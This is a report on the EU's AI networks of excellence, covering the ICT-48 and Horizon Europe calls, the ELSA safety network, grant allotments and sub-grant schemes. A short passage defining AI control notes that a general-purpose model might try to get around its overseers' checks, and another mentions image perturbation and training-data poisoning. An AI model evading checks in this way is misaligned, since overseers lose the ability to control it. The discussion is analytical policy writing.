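# EU Networks of Excellence in AI: From the ICT-48 Networks to the Horizon Europe Lighthouses

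## What a network of excellence is and why the EU funded them for AI

A network of excellence is a group of research centres that receives one European Union (EU) grant to pursue a common research agenda and share people, tools and results. Since 2020 the EU has funded nine of them in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics: four under a funding topic called ICT-48, then five more as part of a planned "European AI lighthouse". According to the European Commission's overview *Networks of Excellence*, they have cost over EUR 100 million and brought together more than 1,000 researchers. Most members are long-established universities and public institutes that continue to employ their own staff, and the grant pays for their joint work.

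### How EU research money reaches a laboratory

The EU has funded research since 1984 through framework programmes, which are multi-year spending plans that set the objectives, the budget and the rules for taking part. Horizon 2020 covered 2014 to 2020. Its successor, Horizon Europe, covers 2021 to 2027 and has a budget of about EUR 95.5 billion, according to the European Commission's *HE Programme Guide* (2025). National governments still fund far more research than the EU does. The European Court of Auditors' *'Networks of Excellence' and 'Integrated Projects' in Community research policy* (2009) described the framework programmes as the largest single public source of research money in the EU, but put their share of all public research funding at only 4 to 5 per cent.

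The Commission spends a framework programme's budget through work programmes, each covering a field for a few years. A work programme contains calls for proposals, which are divided into topics. Each topic describes a problem, the kind of project the Commission wants and roughly how much it will pay. ICT-48-2020 is topic 48 of the work programme on *Information and Communication Technologies* (European Commission, 2019), in the 2020 round.

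Organisations answer a topic with a proposal, usually as a consortium with one member as coordinator. Independent experts score the proposals and the Commission funds the best. The winners then sign a grant agreement, which lists the partners, their activities, the duration and the budget, according to the European Research Executive Agency's *Horizon Europe* guidance. The Commission sends the money to the coordinator, who passes it on to the other partners.

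The European Commission's *General Annexes* to the Horizon 2020 work programme define the two types of grant that matter for the AI networks. A research and innovation action pays for producing new knowledge or testing whether a new technology is feasible, and it needs at least three independent organisations from three different countries. A coordination and support action pays for activities that support research, such as networking, events, policy dialogue and studies, and a single organisation can apply for one. The EU covers all eligible costs for both types.

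ICT-48 combined research and coordination grants. The Commission offered research grants for up to four networks, and a much smaller coordination grant for a project to organise joint events and exchanges among them. These terms appear in the topic text, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, published on CORDIS, the EU's research database. Legally, a network of excellence in 2020 was therefore an ordinary research grant with an unusual list of duties.

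### The diagnosis: strong laboratories, scattered efforts

The case for spending the money this way dates from 25 April 2018, when the European Commission published its first AI strategy in a policy paper, or "Communication", titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. It described Europe as a world leader in AI research but not in the wider economy. Of the 100 institutions whose AI papers attracted the most citations, 32 were European, 30 American and 15 Chinese. But private investment in AI in 2016 was EUR 2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, compared with EUR 6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and EUR 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. The Commission warned that without a bigger effort, the EU risked suffering a brain drain and becoming a consumer of technology developed elsewhere.

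For research, the European Commission first proposed to strengthen existing AI centres across Europe and encourage them to work together. Its *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2018, gave the details. The plan called AI investment in the EU "low and fragmented" and promised to reach "critical mass" through tighter networks of centres, on which the Commission planned to spend EUR 50 million in 2020. The Commission loosely defined an AI excellence centre as a research centre with strong expertise in AI. It wanted the networks to cover Europe geographically and to gather the best teams, two aims that can conflict.

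By the time the Commission wrote the ICT-48 topic, the standard diagnosis was that Europe had many leading centres but "efforts are scattered". The networks were to stop laboratories from duplicating one another's work, and together they would form a "virtual laboratory" where outsiders could find expertise. They were also to run doctoral programmes with industry and keep the graduates in Europe.

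The figures in the 2018 Communication support only part of this. A ranking by citations shows that good institutions exist, but not whether they duplicate each other's work. The gap the Commission measured was in private money, and a closer partnership between universities does little to fill it.

### ELLIS and CLAIRE

Some of the researchers wanted something more expensive. On 24 April 2018, one day before the Communication, specialists in machine learning (methods by which computers learn from data) published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). The ELLIS open letter (2018) called for an intergovernmental organisation like the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, with its own institutes at the best sites, its own recruitment and permanent jobs. Each institute might need around EUR 100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget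 rising to EUR 30 million within ten years. The Commission later set aside EUR 50 million for all the networks together, about half the infrastructure cost of one such institute.

The two plans also rested on different ideas of what was wrong. The signatories thought Europe's problem was keeping individuals: US companies, they wrote, were continuously trying to recruit virtually all the top people in the continent's best groups. The answer to that is a permanent post on competitive terms, which a grant of a few years cannot provide. The Commission worried about departures too, but its main instrument treated the shortage as one of coordination. (It came closer to the idea of a central institution in February 2020, when, as Research Professional News reported in *EU plans lighthouse AI research centre and industry partnership* (2020), it proposed a "lighthouse" centre to coordinate European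 AI research. The later networks took their label from there.)

ELLIS became a formal society on 6 December 2018, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in Montreal. The founding announcement (ELLIS, 2018) named Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Zoubin Ghahramani, Sepp Hochreiter, Cordelia Schmid, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Bernhard Schölkopf and Max Welling among the founders. Bosch and Siemens backed the society, as did Google, Amazon and Facebook, the kind of companies whose recruiting had prompted the letter.

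Researchers in other branches of AI also responded to the open letter. On 18 June 2018, Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) launched the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE, later renamed CAIRNE). It started with 600 signatories and credits both the Communication and the ELLIS letter as its prompts. Their founding document, *A European Vision for AI*, had the motto "all of AI, all of Europe". It proposed a network of existing laboratories plus a central hub with computers, robots and support staff but no permanent scientists. Their model was CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

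The founders used "all of AI" to mean machine learning together with knowledge representation, automated reasoning, planning, optimisation, robotics and the other fields of AI. They expected future applications to combine these techniques, and they argued that people will trust a machine only if it can explain itself. The ELLIS signatories wanted to stay with learning-based methods, which they believed were driving the current revolution and offered the best chance of approaching human-level general intelligence. The two groups still agreed to endorse each other's proposals.

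This disagreement affects safety priorities. Funding should go to combining learning with logic if trust depends on explicit reasoning that a person can inspect, but if the most capable systems are going to be large trained neural networks, the urgent safety problems are the ones those networks have. The ELLIS side has so far been closer to right about capability, since today's general-purpose models are trained neural networks, but this doesn't settle whether learning alone can make them trustworthy.

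When the ICT-48 funding came, CLAIRE and ELLIS already had the well-known scientists the Commission was looking for, spread over many countries and with some experience of working together. By 2020 CLAIRE had over 350 research groups and institutions in 34 countries, along with nine advisory groups. Its members coordinated four of the five winning proposals, according to DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*. ELLIS had launched its research programmes in September 2019 and, according to a timeline from ELLIS (2021), had set up 17 units in ten European countries and Israel. It initiated the fifth winning proposal, ELISE, and built it on its own organisation, as Aalto University reported in *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence*.

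### Trustworthy AI and the three strands of safety research

The Commission wanted the networks to help develop "trustworthy AI", a term with an official meaning. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission had set up to advise it, published its definition in April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI is lawful, ethical and robust, the last in both a technical and a social sense. The group spelled this out in seven requirements:

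- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system resists attack, works accurately and reproducibly, and has a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can trace and understand its decisions.
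- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all.
- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits people, including future generations, and does not damage the environment.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

Trustworthy AI is a much wider field than AI safety. For example, a project that cuts the energy use of a recommendation system contributes to trustworthy AI but is not safety research. AI safety research, meaning research on preventing harm from AI systems, has three strands that need to be described separately because they use different methods and often involve different people.

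Research on robustness and security examines whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or an adversary interferes. An attacker may make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, or may add corrupted examples to the training data.

A typical problem in privacy research is a trained model that leaks personal details from its training data. For human oversight, the expert group distinguished arrangements in which a person can intervene in each decision ("human-in-the-loop"), monitors the system as it runs ("human-on-the-loop"), or decides whether and how to use it ("human-in-command").

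Alignment and control research concerns general-purpose models, which can write, program and act on a user's behalf across many tasks. Alignment means getting such a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, and control means limiting the harm if it doesn't. Control differs from ordinary oversight because researchers have to allow for the possibility that the model will try to get around their checks. A radiologist who checks the output of a tumour detector does not have to worry about that. A laboratory can be excellent at protecting image classifiers without having anyone who works on alignment or control.

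The expert group's requirements include robustness, privacy and oversight but have no separate heading for alignment, although Hoos and colleagues had listed "value alignment" among the open problems that CLAIRE should study. They also wanted European scientists to issue a manifesto on the limits of responsible AI use that would anticipate the consequences of human-level AI, much as the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955 did for physicists.

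Little of that reached the first call. The ICT-48 topic mentions "safety" as a research subject only once, in a parenthesis with explainability, reliability and similar terms, under one of four technology areas. The Commission let applicants choose "one or several" of the four, so a consortium could have won a grant without proposing any safety research. In their joint research agenda of 2024, the networks added a priority on safe and reliable foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different applications. It focused on how these models affect AI research and on compliance with regulation, rather than on alignment and control.

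### What would count as lasting capacity

The Commission introduced networks of excellence in the Sixth Framework Programme (2002 to 2006), before the EU took an interest in AI. They were meant to achieve what the European Court of Auditors described as a "substantial and lasting integration" of the partners' research. EU money would start a network, which was supposed to fund itself after four or five years on average. Many networks found that too short, according to European Sources Online's *University networks look for longer life*. CORDIS reported in *NoEs call for additional EU support to guarantee permanence* that 56 of them had jointly asked the Commission for further help. The auditors later found that the networks had often not achieved self-sustaining integration. For ICT-48, the Commission kept the name and again cited fragmentation as a problem, but it did not require a network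 to outlive its grant.

Lasting capacity in safety research means researchers, tools and organisations that still do this research after the grant ends and would not be doing it without the grant. Integration is the wrong measure of it, because ten laboratories could meet for decades without hiring anyone to work on safety. Europe would be better off even if they stopped collaborating when the grant ended, provided each kept a safety group that it did not have before.

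The first half of that definition is easier to check. A research group that has found new funding passes, as does a testing tool that people still maintain and use. A paper or website does not pass by itself, however good it is. A surviving organisation counts only if it does safety research. That condition would apply to a body like the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a charity left behind by PASCAL, an earlier European machine-learning network. The foundation was still active enough in 2018 to endorse ELLIS.

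The second half, which evaluators call additionality, is harder. European laboratories get most of their public money from sources other than the EU, so a professor who worked on robustness under an EU grant might well have done the same work under a national one. The EU paid all the eligible costs, so the partners did not have to show how much they valued the work by contributing their own money. ELLIS and CLAIRE, the most visible organisations around the networks, were both running before the first grant began, so their survival is weak evidence of what the grants achieved. Much better evidence would be a safety group that began under a network, had no other likely funder at the time, and is now funded by someone else.

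## The calls, the winning projects and who led them

The EU funded nine networks and one coordination project through four funding topics, one in 2020, two in 2021 and one in 2022. In 2020 the applicants chose what to study, but in 2021 the Commission set safety as the subject of one network.

### ICT-48: four networks on subjects of their own

The Commission suggested a grant of up to EUR 12 million for each network and up to EUR 2 million for the coordination project, though applicants could ask for other amounts. Four networks and the coordination project, all at the suggested maximum, come to EUR 50 million, the amount the Commission had planned to spend in 2020.

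The topic text on CORDIS required each network to be led by well-known scientists from major centres and to include industrial research teams. The partners had to write a common research agenda with targets and show their progress on use cases, meaning practical problems that matter to industry. They also had to run the doctoral programmes with industry and find ways to turn research into products, for instance through incubators. They were to put their tools and algorithms on the AI-on-demand platform, an EU-funded website that the Commission hoped would become the one place to look for European AI resources. Each network could pass up to 20 per cent of its grant to outside organisations as sub-grants.

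On the research itself the Commission was much less demanding. It listed four technology areas and let applicants pick:

- foundations of AI and approaches for trusted AI
- the next generation of intelligent robots
- perception and interaction with people
- AI hardware and "AI at the edge", which means running AI on devices such as cars and cameras instead of in distant data centres

Safety came under the first area. The winners' subjects therefore show what established research communities wanted to do when nobody prescribed a topic.

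The Commission had picked its four networks by April 2020 (ECIU, 2020). Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden led TAILOR, which set out to combine machine learning with optimisation (finding the best option under constraints) and automated reasoning. Heintz also sat on the High-Level Expert Group that had defined trustworthy AI in 2019. Samuel Kaski of Aalto University in Finland led ELISE, the machine-learning network. Its proposal received the top scores of the round, according to Aalto University.

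HumanE-AI-Net worked on AI systems that people can understand and that adapt to people. Paul Lukowicz of DFKI coordinated it, and said in idw's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020) that society will accept AI only if its decisions are comprehensible. Yiannis Kompatsiaris of the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Thessaloniki led AI4Media, which dealt with AI in the media. CORDIS describes a consortium of nine universities, nine research centres and twelve industrial partners, plus 35 associate members.

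Of the four networks, TAILOR came closest to safety research, though none made preventing harm its main subject. TAILOR's stated objective was AI that is reliable, safe, transparent and respectful of human agency, with safeguards to minimise harm and mechanisms to maximise benefit. It pursued safety as one property of trustworthy systems.

### VISION, the coordination project

The fifth ICT-48 grant went to VISION, led by Holger Hoos at Leiden University. The Commission thought one project could save the other four networks some of the work of each organising their own events, staff exchanges and calls for sub-grants. VISION was also supposed to spread good practice among the networks, help them reach companies and the public, and identify AI courses that universities could add to master's degrees outside computing.

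The International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), a shared doctoral training programme that VISION and the four networks founded together, looks like the most durable product of this cooperation. VISION also ran workshops with TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and CLAIRE where researchers and companies discussed what AI research a sector needed. The first three covered the public sector, mobility and healthcare, according to CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, TAILOR's report on its first 18 months. The European Commission notes that the networks later mapped who does what in European AI and robotics research, with VISION's support.

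The projects started in September 2020, during the pandemic. TAILOR, which was meant to bring people together, held no physical project meetings in its first 18 months and met by video instead.

It is hard to say how much VISION added, because Hoos was a founder of CLAIRE and CLAIRE co-organised the workshops. CLAIRE already had hundreds of member groups and might have held similar events without the grant. AIDA is more likely to have been something new, since it joined networks from both the CLAIRE and ELLIS sides.

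The Commission did not attach a coordination project to the later network topics. Instead, it told applicants to include dedicated tasks for working with the ICT-48 networks and the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, through which the Commission, companies and researchers plan EU funding for these fields. A separate EUR 13 million topic funded the partnership's coordination.

### The 2021 topic on safe and secure AI

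HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01-03 offered EUR 9 million for a single network on "safe and secure AI addressing safety and security by design". Safety by design means that engineers deal with hazards while they are building a system, not after it has failed. The Commission wanted AI researchers to work with specialists in safety engineering and cybersecurity, and to contribute to standards and certification as well as science. Ideal-ist's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, which reproduces the topic text, lists three research areas:

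- Technical robustness and safety, including methods for evaluating how resilient a system is and standard ways of measuring robustness.
- Privacy-preserving techniques and infrastructures.
- Human agency and oversight, including explanations that help people detect, prevent or recover from harm.

These areas closely follow three of the expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They cover robustness, security, privacy and oversight, but not the alignment or control of general-purpose models. The list was explicitly open-ended, so a consortium could have added alignment. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* shows that the winner, ELSA, instead gave its three research programmes almost the same names as the three areas. Applications closed on 21 October 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the Commission and the applicants made their plans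 when general-purpose models had little place in EU policy.

The topic also set a target for practical readiness, which ICT-48 had not done. The EU grades technologies from level 1, where researchers have observed only the basic principles, to level 9, a system proven in use. The network was to take technologies from level 2 or 3 to level 4 or 5, where they work in a laboratory or a realistic test environment. This target suits a privacy tool or a robustness test, which can become a prototype within a few years, but it is a poor fit for the more theoretical parts of alignment, where researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like.

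Only two consortia applied for the safety network, so EUR 4.5 million was available per proposal. In the same call, 38 consortia applied for ordinary projects under a topic on "verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency" for trustworthy AI. That topic had a budget of EUR 36 million, or about EUR 0.95 million per proposal. The whole call had EUR 206 million for 206 proposals, or EUR 1 million per proposal.

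The 38 proposals suggest that many European groups wanted to study robustness, at least when they could do so in an ordinary project. The form of the network grant probably discouraged them more than its subject, safety. A bid for the network had to unite the best teams in Europe, and many leading machine-learning researchers already belonged to ELLIS, on which ELSA built. A rival would have had to assemble a second set of comparable laboratories to compete for a single grant.

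Still, the evaluators had only two proposals to choose from, so they had very little say in what a European safety network should be. Passing the quality threshold was also common, since 137 of the 206 proposals in the call did so. Beating one competitor is weak evidence that ELSA was the best network Europe could have built, though it may well have been.

The neighbouring topic's bigger budget also matters when judging whether the network led to research that would not have happened otherwise. Some of the EUR 36 million was for energy efficiency and transparency rather than safety. But a laboratory with a good idea about robustness could have applied to that topic in the same call, and it might have done the same research without a network.

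### Robotics in 2021 and an open topic in 2022

The other topic of 2021, HORIZON-CL4-2021-DIGITAL-EMERGING-01-12, was for a network in AI-powered robotics. Its text, in CORDIS's *European Network of Excellence Centres in Robotics (RIA)*, repeats many of the ICT-48 requirements and adds one for closer contact with industry and, where relevant, trade unions and citizens' groups. The Commission encouraged applicants to bring in social scientists to study why people do or don't accept robots. The text does not mention safety, although robots can injure people. euROBIN, led by Alin Albu-Schäffer at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), won the grant.

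In 2022 the Commission opened another call, HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-02-02. CORDIS's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* lists two subjects. The first, "next generation AI", meant new methods that improve technical performance, including accuracy, robustness and verifiability. The second was any priority in the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership's strategic agenda that the earlier networks did not yet cover. Applicants also had to plan how to release the data and software others would need to repeat their experiments.

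Three networks came out of this topic. ELIAS, led by Nicu Sebe at the University of Trento, studies how AI can use less computing power, how it can model the effects of policy on society, and how it affects individuals. ENFIELD works on trustworthy and "green" AI, and DFKI coordinates dAIEDGE, which works on edge AI. All applicants had to explain how they complemented the existing networks. Because ELSA already covered safety, this requirement gave applicants a reason to focus on other subjects.

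dAIEDGE signed its grant agreement in June 2023 and started that September, according to CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI*. ChatGPT was by then nine months old, and governments were starting to discuss the risks of general-purpose models. The EU's newest networks were beginning work under a topic it had written earlier.

### The ten projects

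In the table, the number of organisations excludes the coordinator. It includes affiliated bodies that did not sign the grant agreement, because CORDIS lists them too. A tilde marks the Commission's guide figure for a grant, and a dash marks an entry left open.

| Project | Topic | Coordinator | Lead scientist | Other organisations | EU contribution (EUR million) | First planned end | Later end date | Subject |
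|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | ICT-48-2020 | Linköping University | Fredrik Heintz | 58 | ~12 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Learning, optimisation and reasoning for trustworthy AI |
| ELISE | ICT-48-2020 | Aalto University | Samuel Kaski | 29 | 11.98 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Machine learning |
| HumanE-AI-Net | ICT-48-2020 | DFKI | Paul Lukowicz | – | 12.00 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | AI that works with people |
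| AI4Media | ICT-48-2020 | Centre for Research and Technology Hellas | Yiannis Kompatsiaris | 32 | ~12 | Aug 2024 | No change | AI for media and society |
| VISION | ICT-48-2020 | Leiden University | Holger Hoos | – | ~2 | – | – | Coordination of the four networks |
| ELSA | HUMAN-01-03 (2021) | CISPA | Mario Fritz | 25 | 7.43 | 2025 | Aug 2026 | Secure and safe AI |
| euROBIN | DIGITAL-EMERGING-01-12 (2021) | DLR | Alin Albu-Schäffer | – | – | – | – | AI-powered robotics |
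| ELIAS | HUMAN-02-02 (2022) | University of Trento | Nicu Sebe | 34 | – | – | – | AI for a sustainable society |
| ENFIELD | HUMAN-02-02 (2022) | – | – | – | – | – | – | Trustworthy and green AI |
| dAIEDGE | HUMAN-02-02 (2022) | DFKI | – | 29 | 10.75 | Aug 2026 | – | AI at the edge |

CORDIS lists 58 participants in TAILOR besides Linköping, but the project's own count is 54 partners from 20 countries, plus around 100 laboratories that joined the network without belonging to the consortium. Adding up the rows would not give the number of European AI laboratories, because the networks overlap. Inria, the French computing institute, is in TAILOR, ELSA, ELIAS and dAIEDGE.

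Several of the networks were extended. Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* gives 31 August 2023 as TAILOR's end date, while the University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* gives 31 August 2024. CIIRC CTU's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence* has ELISE running to August 2023, but ELLIS records that it ended in August 2024. HumanE-AI-Net was initially funded for three years and ran for four. AI4Media is the exception, because its *Initial Call Documentation* (2022) already gives a duration of 48 months. The Commission extended ELSA from 2025 to August 2026, according to the Computer Vision Center's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025).

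The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, where Mario Fritz is on the faculty, coordinates ELSA. A cybersecurity institute suited a network that had to combine AI research with security. Having one as coordinator also made the network likely to focus more on attackers and leaks of personal data than on models with goals of their own.

### Which networks came from CLAIRE and which from ELLIS

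CLAIRE members coordinated the ICT-48 projects TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, AI4Media and VISION, while ELISE came from ELLIS. But CLAIRE is a large confederation, so a coordinator's membership is a loose tie and doesn't show that CLAIRE conceived HumanE-AI-Net or AI4Media. TAILOR has a closer connection to CLAIRE. In *TAILOR*, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) calls the network a "proud brainchild of the CLAIRE initiative". The network also shares CLAIRE's scientific position. According to its proposal, AI can become trustworthy only by integrating learning with optimisation and reasoning.

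Under Horizon Europe, ELLIS had clearer successes than CLAIRE. ELSA and ELIAS both describe themselves as building on and expanding ELLIS. ELIAS's work included developing ELLIS's criteria for excellence, so part of its grant paid for strengthening an existing organisation. euROBIN, ENFIELD and dAIEDGE are harder to assign to either family. Robotics and edge computing have their own research communities, although one of CLAIRE's founders is based at DFKI, which coordinates dAIEDGE.

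The EU's safety network therefore came from the side that had backed machine learning. ELSA's researchers knew the technology behind general-purpose models well, but the network's origin makes its additional effect harder to identify. According to the objective on CORDIS, ELLIS was "fully operational", and ELSA would connect over 100 organisations and more than 337 ELLIS fellows and scholars, who together held 113 grants from the European Research Council, the EU's funder of individual scientists. This was a good reason to fund ELSA, but it also means that many of the people in the network had posts, reputations and other grants before ELSA began.

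### Checking the total

The European Commission says it has invested over EUR 100 million in the networks. Four of the grants total EUR 42.2 million. HumanE-AI-Net received EUR 11,996,875, according to CORDIS's Polish-language results page *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*. ELISE received EUR 11.984 million, dAIEDGE EUR 10,746,872 and ELSA EUR 7,434,059.

HumanE-AI-Net and ELISE both came within EUR 20,000 of the suggested EUR 12 million, so it is reasonable to assume that TAILOR and AI4Media received about EUR 12 million each and VISION about EUR 2 million. That brings the total to EUR 68.2 million. For the Commission's figure to be right, euROBIN, ELIAS and ENFIELD would need to have received about EUR 32 million together, or EUR 10.6 million each, which is almost exactly what dAIEDGE received. The official total is thus plausible, though on these assumptions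 it exceeds EUR 100 million only narrowly, and only if VISION is included.

ELSA had somewhat more funding than its EU grant alone. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* lists about EUR 7.5 million from the EU and EUR 2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Neither country was part of Horizon Europe's funding arrangements when ELSA began, so seven of ELSA's 26 organisations, including Oxford, ETH Zurich and the Alan Turing Institute, took part without EU money. Under Horizon 2020, British and Swiss members of TAILOR had been ordinary participants.

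Even with the national money, ELSA had less funding than dAIEDGE or any of the four ICT-48 networks. Its EU grant was about 7 per cent of the EUR 100 million and had to fund the work of 19 organisations on robustness, privacy and human oversight.

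## How the grants reached laboratories, companies and doctoral students

ELSA's coordinator, CISPA, was allotted EUR 3,430,875 of the network's EUR 7,434,059 EU grant, or 46 per cent, according to Research.fi. The other 18 recipients share EUR 4.0 million. Five of them are companies, which together have about a tenth of the grant, so almost all the money went to universities and research institutes.

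| Recipient of ELSA's EU grant | Country | Allotment (EUR) |
|---|---|---|
| CISPA | Germany | 3,430,875 |
| Computer Vision Center | Spain | 532,291 |
| European Molecular Biology Laboratory | Germany | 415,000 |
| University of Helsinki | Finland | 340,013 |
| Valeo (car parts) | France | 336,250 |
| CINI (a consortium of Italian university computing groups) | Italy | 312,500 |
| Inria | France | 268,750 |
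| Italian Institute of Technology | Italy | 231,750 |
| Max Planck Society | Germany | 231,250 |
| University of Modena and Reggio Emilia | Italy | 217,260 |
| KTH Royal Institute of Technology | Sweden | 209,500 |
| Leonardo (defence and aerospace) | Italy | 158,620 |
| Universities of Milan, Genoa and Cagliari | Italy | 143,750 each |
| PAL Robotics | Spain | 87,500 |
| Pluribus One (cybersecurity) | Italy | 81,250 |
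| Polytechnic University of Turin | Italy | 75,000 |
| Yooz (document processing) | France | 75,000 |

### What an allotment pays for

An allotment is the most a partner can receive, and the partner has to show real costs to claim it. These are mostly researchers' working time, with some travel and equipment. Horizon Europe then adds a flat 25 per cent of most of those costs for overheads such as offices and administration. Several of ELSA's allotments look like round budgets plus this 25 per cent. For instance, three Italian universities were each allotted EUR 143,750, which is EUR 115,000 plus 25 per cent.

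The median recipient, the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, received EUR 217,260. Over ELSA's planned three years, this is about EUR 72,000 a year, or EUR 58,000 after overheads. In much of western Europe, that covers one doctoral student or junior postdoc and a few conference trips. In Italy, where junior researchers earn less, it may cover slightly more. It would not also pay for the supervising professor or the computing power needed to train a large model. When the Commission gave ELSA a fourth year, CISPA's announcement mentioned no additional money. If there was none, the median falls to about EUR 54,000 a year before overheads.

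ELSA gave EUR 720,000 to outside companies, which left EUR 6.7 million. At EUR 72,000 a year, that would pay for about 31 posts across the whole network for three years. The real number must be lower, because the partners also had to pay for management, events and equipment. ELSA had promised to connect more than 337 ELLIS fellows and scholars, so other funders must have paid for the work that most of them contributed.

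CISPA's allotment was large partly because it ran the project and, as coordinator, probably also held the money for outside companies. Research.fi gives only a total for CISPA, but the companies' share can be estimated from the competitions ELSA held for them. Lancaster University's *ELSA Industry Call* advertised funding for the best six applicants in the first competition. ELSA chose five, and then seven in the second, at EUR 60,000 each. The original budget was therefore very likely for two rounds of six, or EUR 720,000, which is 21 per cent of CISPA's allotment.

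That would leave CISPA EUR 2.7 million for coordination, travel grants and its own research, still over a third of the grant. Even if ELSA had budgeted the maximum the rules allowed for outside organisations (a fifth of the grant, or EUR 1.49 million), CISPA would have kept EUR 1.94 million, more than three times the next-largest allotment.

Lasting capacity depends partly on how much money each partner receives. A share of EUR 2 million or more can build up a research group, whereas a single post at a partner university usually ends with the contract. If ELSA's grant created a new safety group anywhere, it was most likely at CISPA. But CISPA is a national research centre with a core budget from the German federal and state governments, so it had more scope than most partners to do such research without the grant.

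### Why Oxford and Zurich show no EU money

CORDIS lists seven "partners" of ELSA separately from the participants, and Research.fi gives no funding amount for any of them. Four are British: the University of Oxford, Lancaster University, the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute. The other three are the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss subsidiary of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

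A country outside the EU can join a framework programme by "association", which means it pays into the budget and its laboratories can receive grants on roughly the same terms as those in member states. When ELSA started in September 2022, neither Britain nor Switzerland had an association agreement for Horizon Europe. The EU was holding up Britain's during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, and Switzerland had broken off talks on its wider relations with the EU. British and Swiss researchers could still join a consortium, but they needed funding from outside the programme.

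Both governments had promised to pay researchers who won places this way, and the EUR 2.5 million that ELLIS reported for ELSA came from this funding. Britain joined Horizon Europe in January 2024, but only for new calls, so a project funded under a 2021 call did not benefit.

The EUR 2.5 million in national money comes to about EUR 357,000 for each of the seven partners that the EU did not pay, compared with an average of EUR 222,000 for the 18 EU recipients other than CISPA. The seven may not have shared the money equally, and NVIDIA may have taken none, but they were probably no worse off than the partners the EU paid. The national money also belongs in any account of what ELSA achieved, because the two governments paid it only once an EU consortium had won.

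Under this arrangement, ELSA could not give EU money to Oxford, a founding member, but it gave EUR 60,000 of that money to Algomo, a British chatbot company that had won a place in its first competition.

### Sub-grants and microprojects

Algomo received a sub-grant. Besides the 20 per cent limit on the total, Horizon Europe normally allowed each recipient at most EUR 60,000. The recipient signs a short contract with the network instead of joining the EU grant agreement, and usually gets a lump sum for an agreed piece of work. A small company therefore does not have to do the cost accounting required of partners.

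TAILOR's Connectivity Fund paid for research visits of one to twelve months, which had to be between a laboratory in the network and one outside it, in either direction, according to TAILOR's *Connectivity Fund*. Applicants needed a research idea, a letter of invitation, and a publication record or other proof that they worked in AI. The fund also supported workshops, but only by paying for guests from outside TAILOR. It had a scientific board and three application deadlines a year, in March, July and November, according to Futurium's *Call for applications*.

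The boundary rule was a sensible way to stop 54 partners from spending the money on visits to one another. TAILOR particularly wanted visits that gave young researchers experience in an excellent laboratory, brought in expertise that the network lacked, or linked it to other European AI projects. The fund opened while travel was restricted, and the network said in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* that it expected more interest once people could travel again. AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund* gives 30 April 2024 as the last deadline, four months before the project ended.

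A twelve-month visit can change what a young researcher works on, but the fund did not require visits to address safety or even trustworthy AI, and visitors usually returned to the same job.

HumanE-AI-Net kept more of its money among its partners and spent it on microprojects, in which researchers from at least two partners worked together for one to four months on a small, well-defined problem. The network started nearly 70 microprojects in its first 18 months and counted 82 publications over the same period, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. It then put the results on the AI-on-demand platform as "research bundles".

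Microprojects addressed a weakness of EU grants, which require partners to describe their work years in advance. HumanE-AI-Net could instead take up a new subject within months. But nobody recruits a doctoral student for a four-month project, so existing staff must have done nearly all the work. Many of the 82 papers must also have grown out of research already under way, because a paper usually takes longer than four months to research, write and get through peer review.

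### Three networks that paid companies

ELISE supported small and medium-sized companies, which the EU defines as those with fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets. ELISE (2022) published detailed rules for its second open call, in which it offered 16 companies up to EUR 60,000 each for six months' work. The selection had up to five stages:

1. ELISE checked that applicants were eligible. Its own partners and their employees were not.
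2. If more than 100 proposals were left, software scored them on seven weighted criteria.
3. Two outside AI experts marked each proposal from 0 to 5 for excellence, impact and implementation. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total.
4. A committee of ELISE partners and two outside experts chose 24 to 32 finalists.
5. The finalists presented their projects to the committee online, and it picked the winners.

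ELISE's automatic scoring gave applicants up to 15 points out of 100 for experience in AI, and up to 55 for experience in the target market, commercial progress, scalability and market opportunity combined. ELISE also preferred technologies at level 6 or 7 on the EU's readiness scale, whereas ELSA was supposed to reach level 4 or 5 by the end of its research. Applicants had to complete an ethics self-assessment, but the scoring criteria did not include preventing harm.

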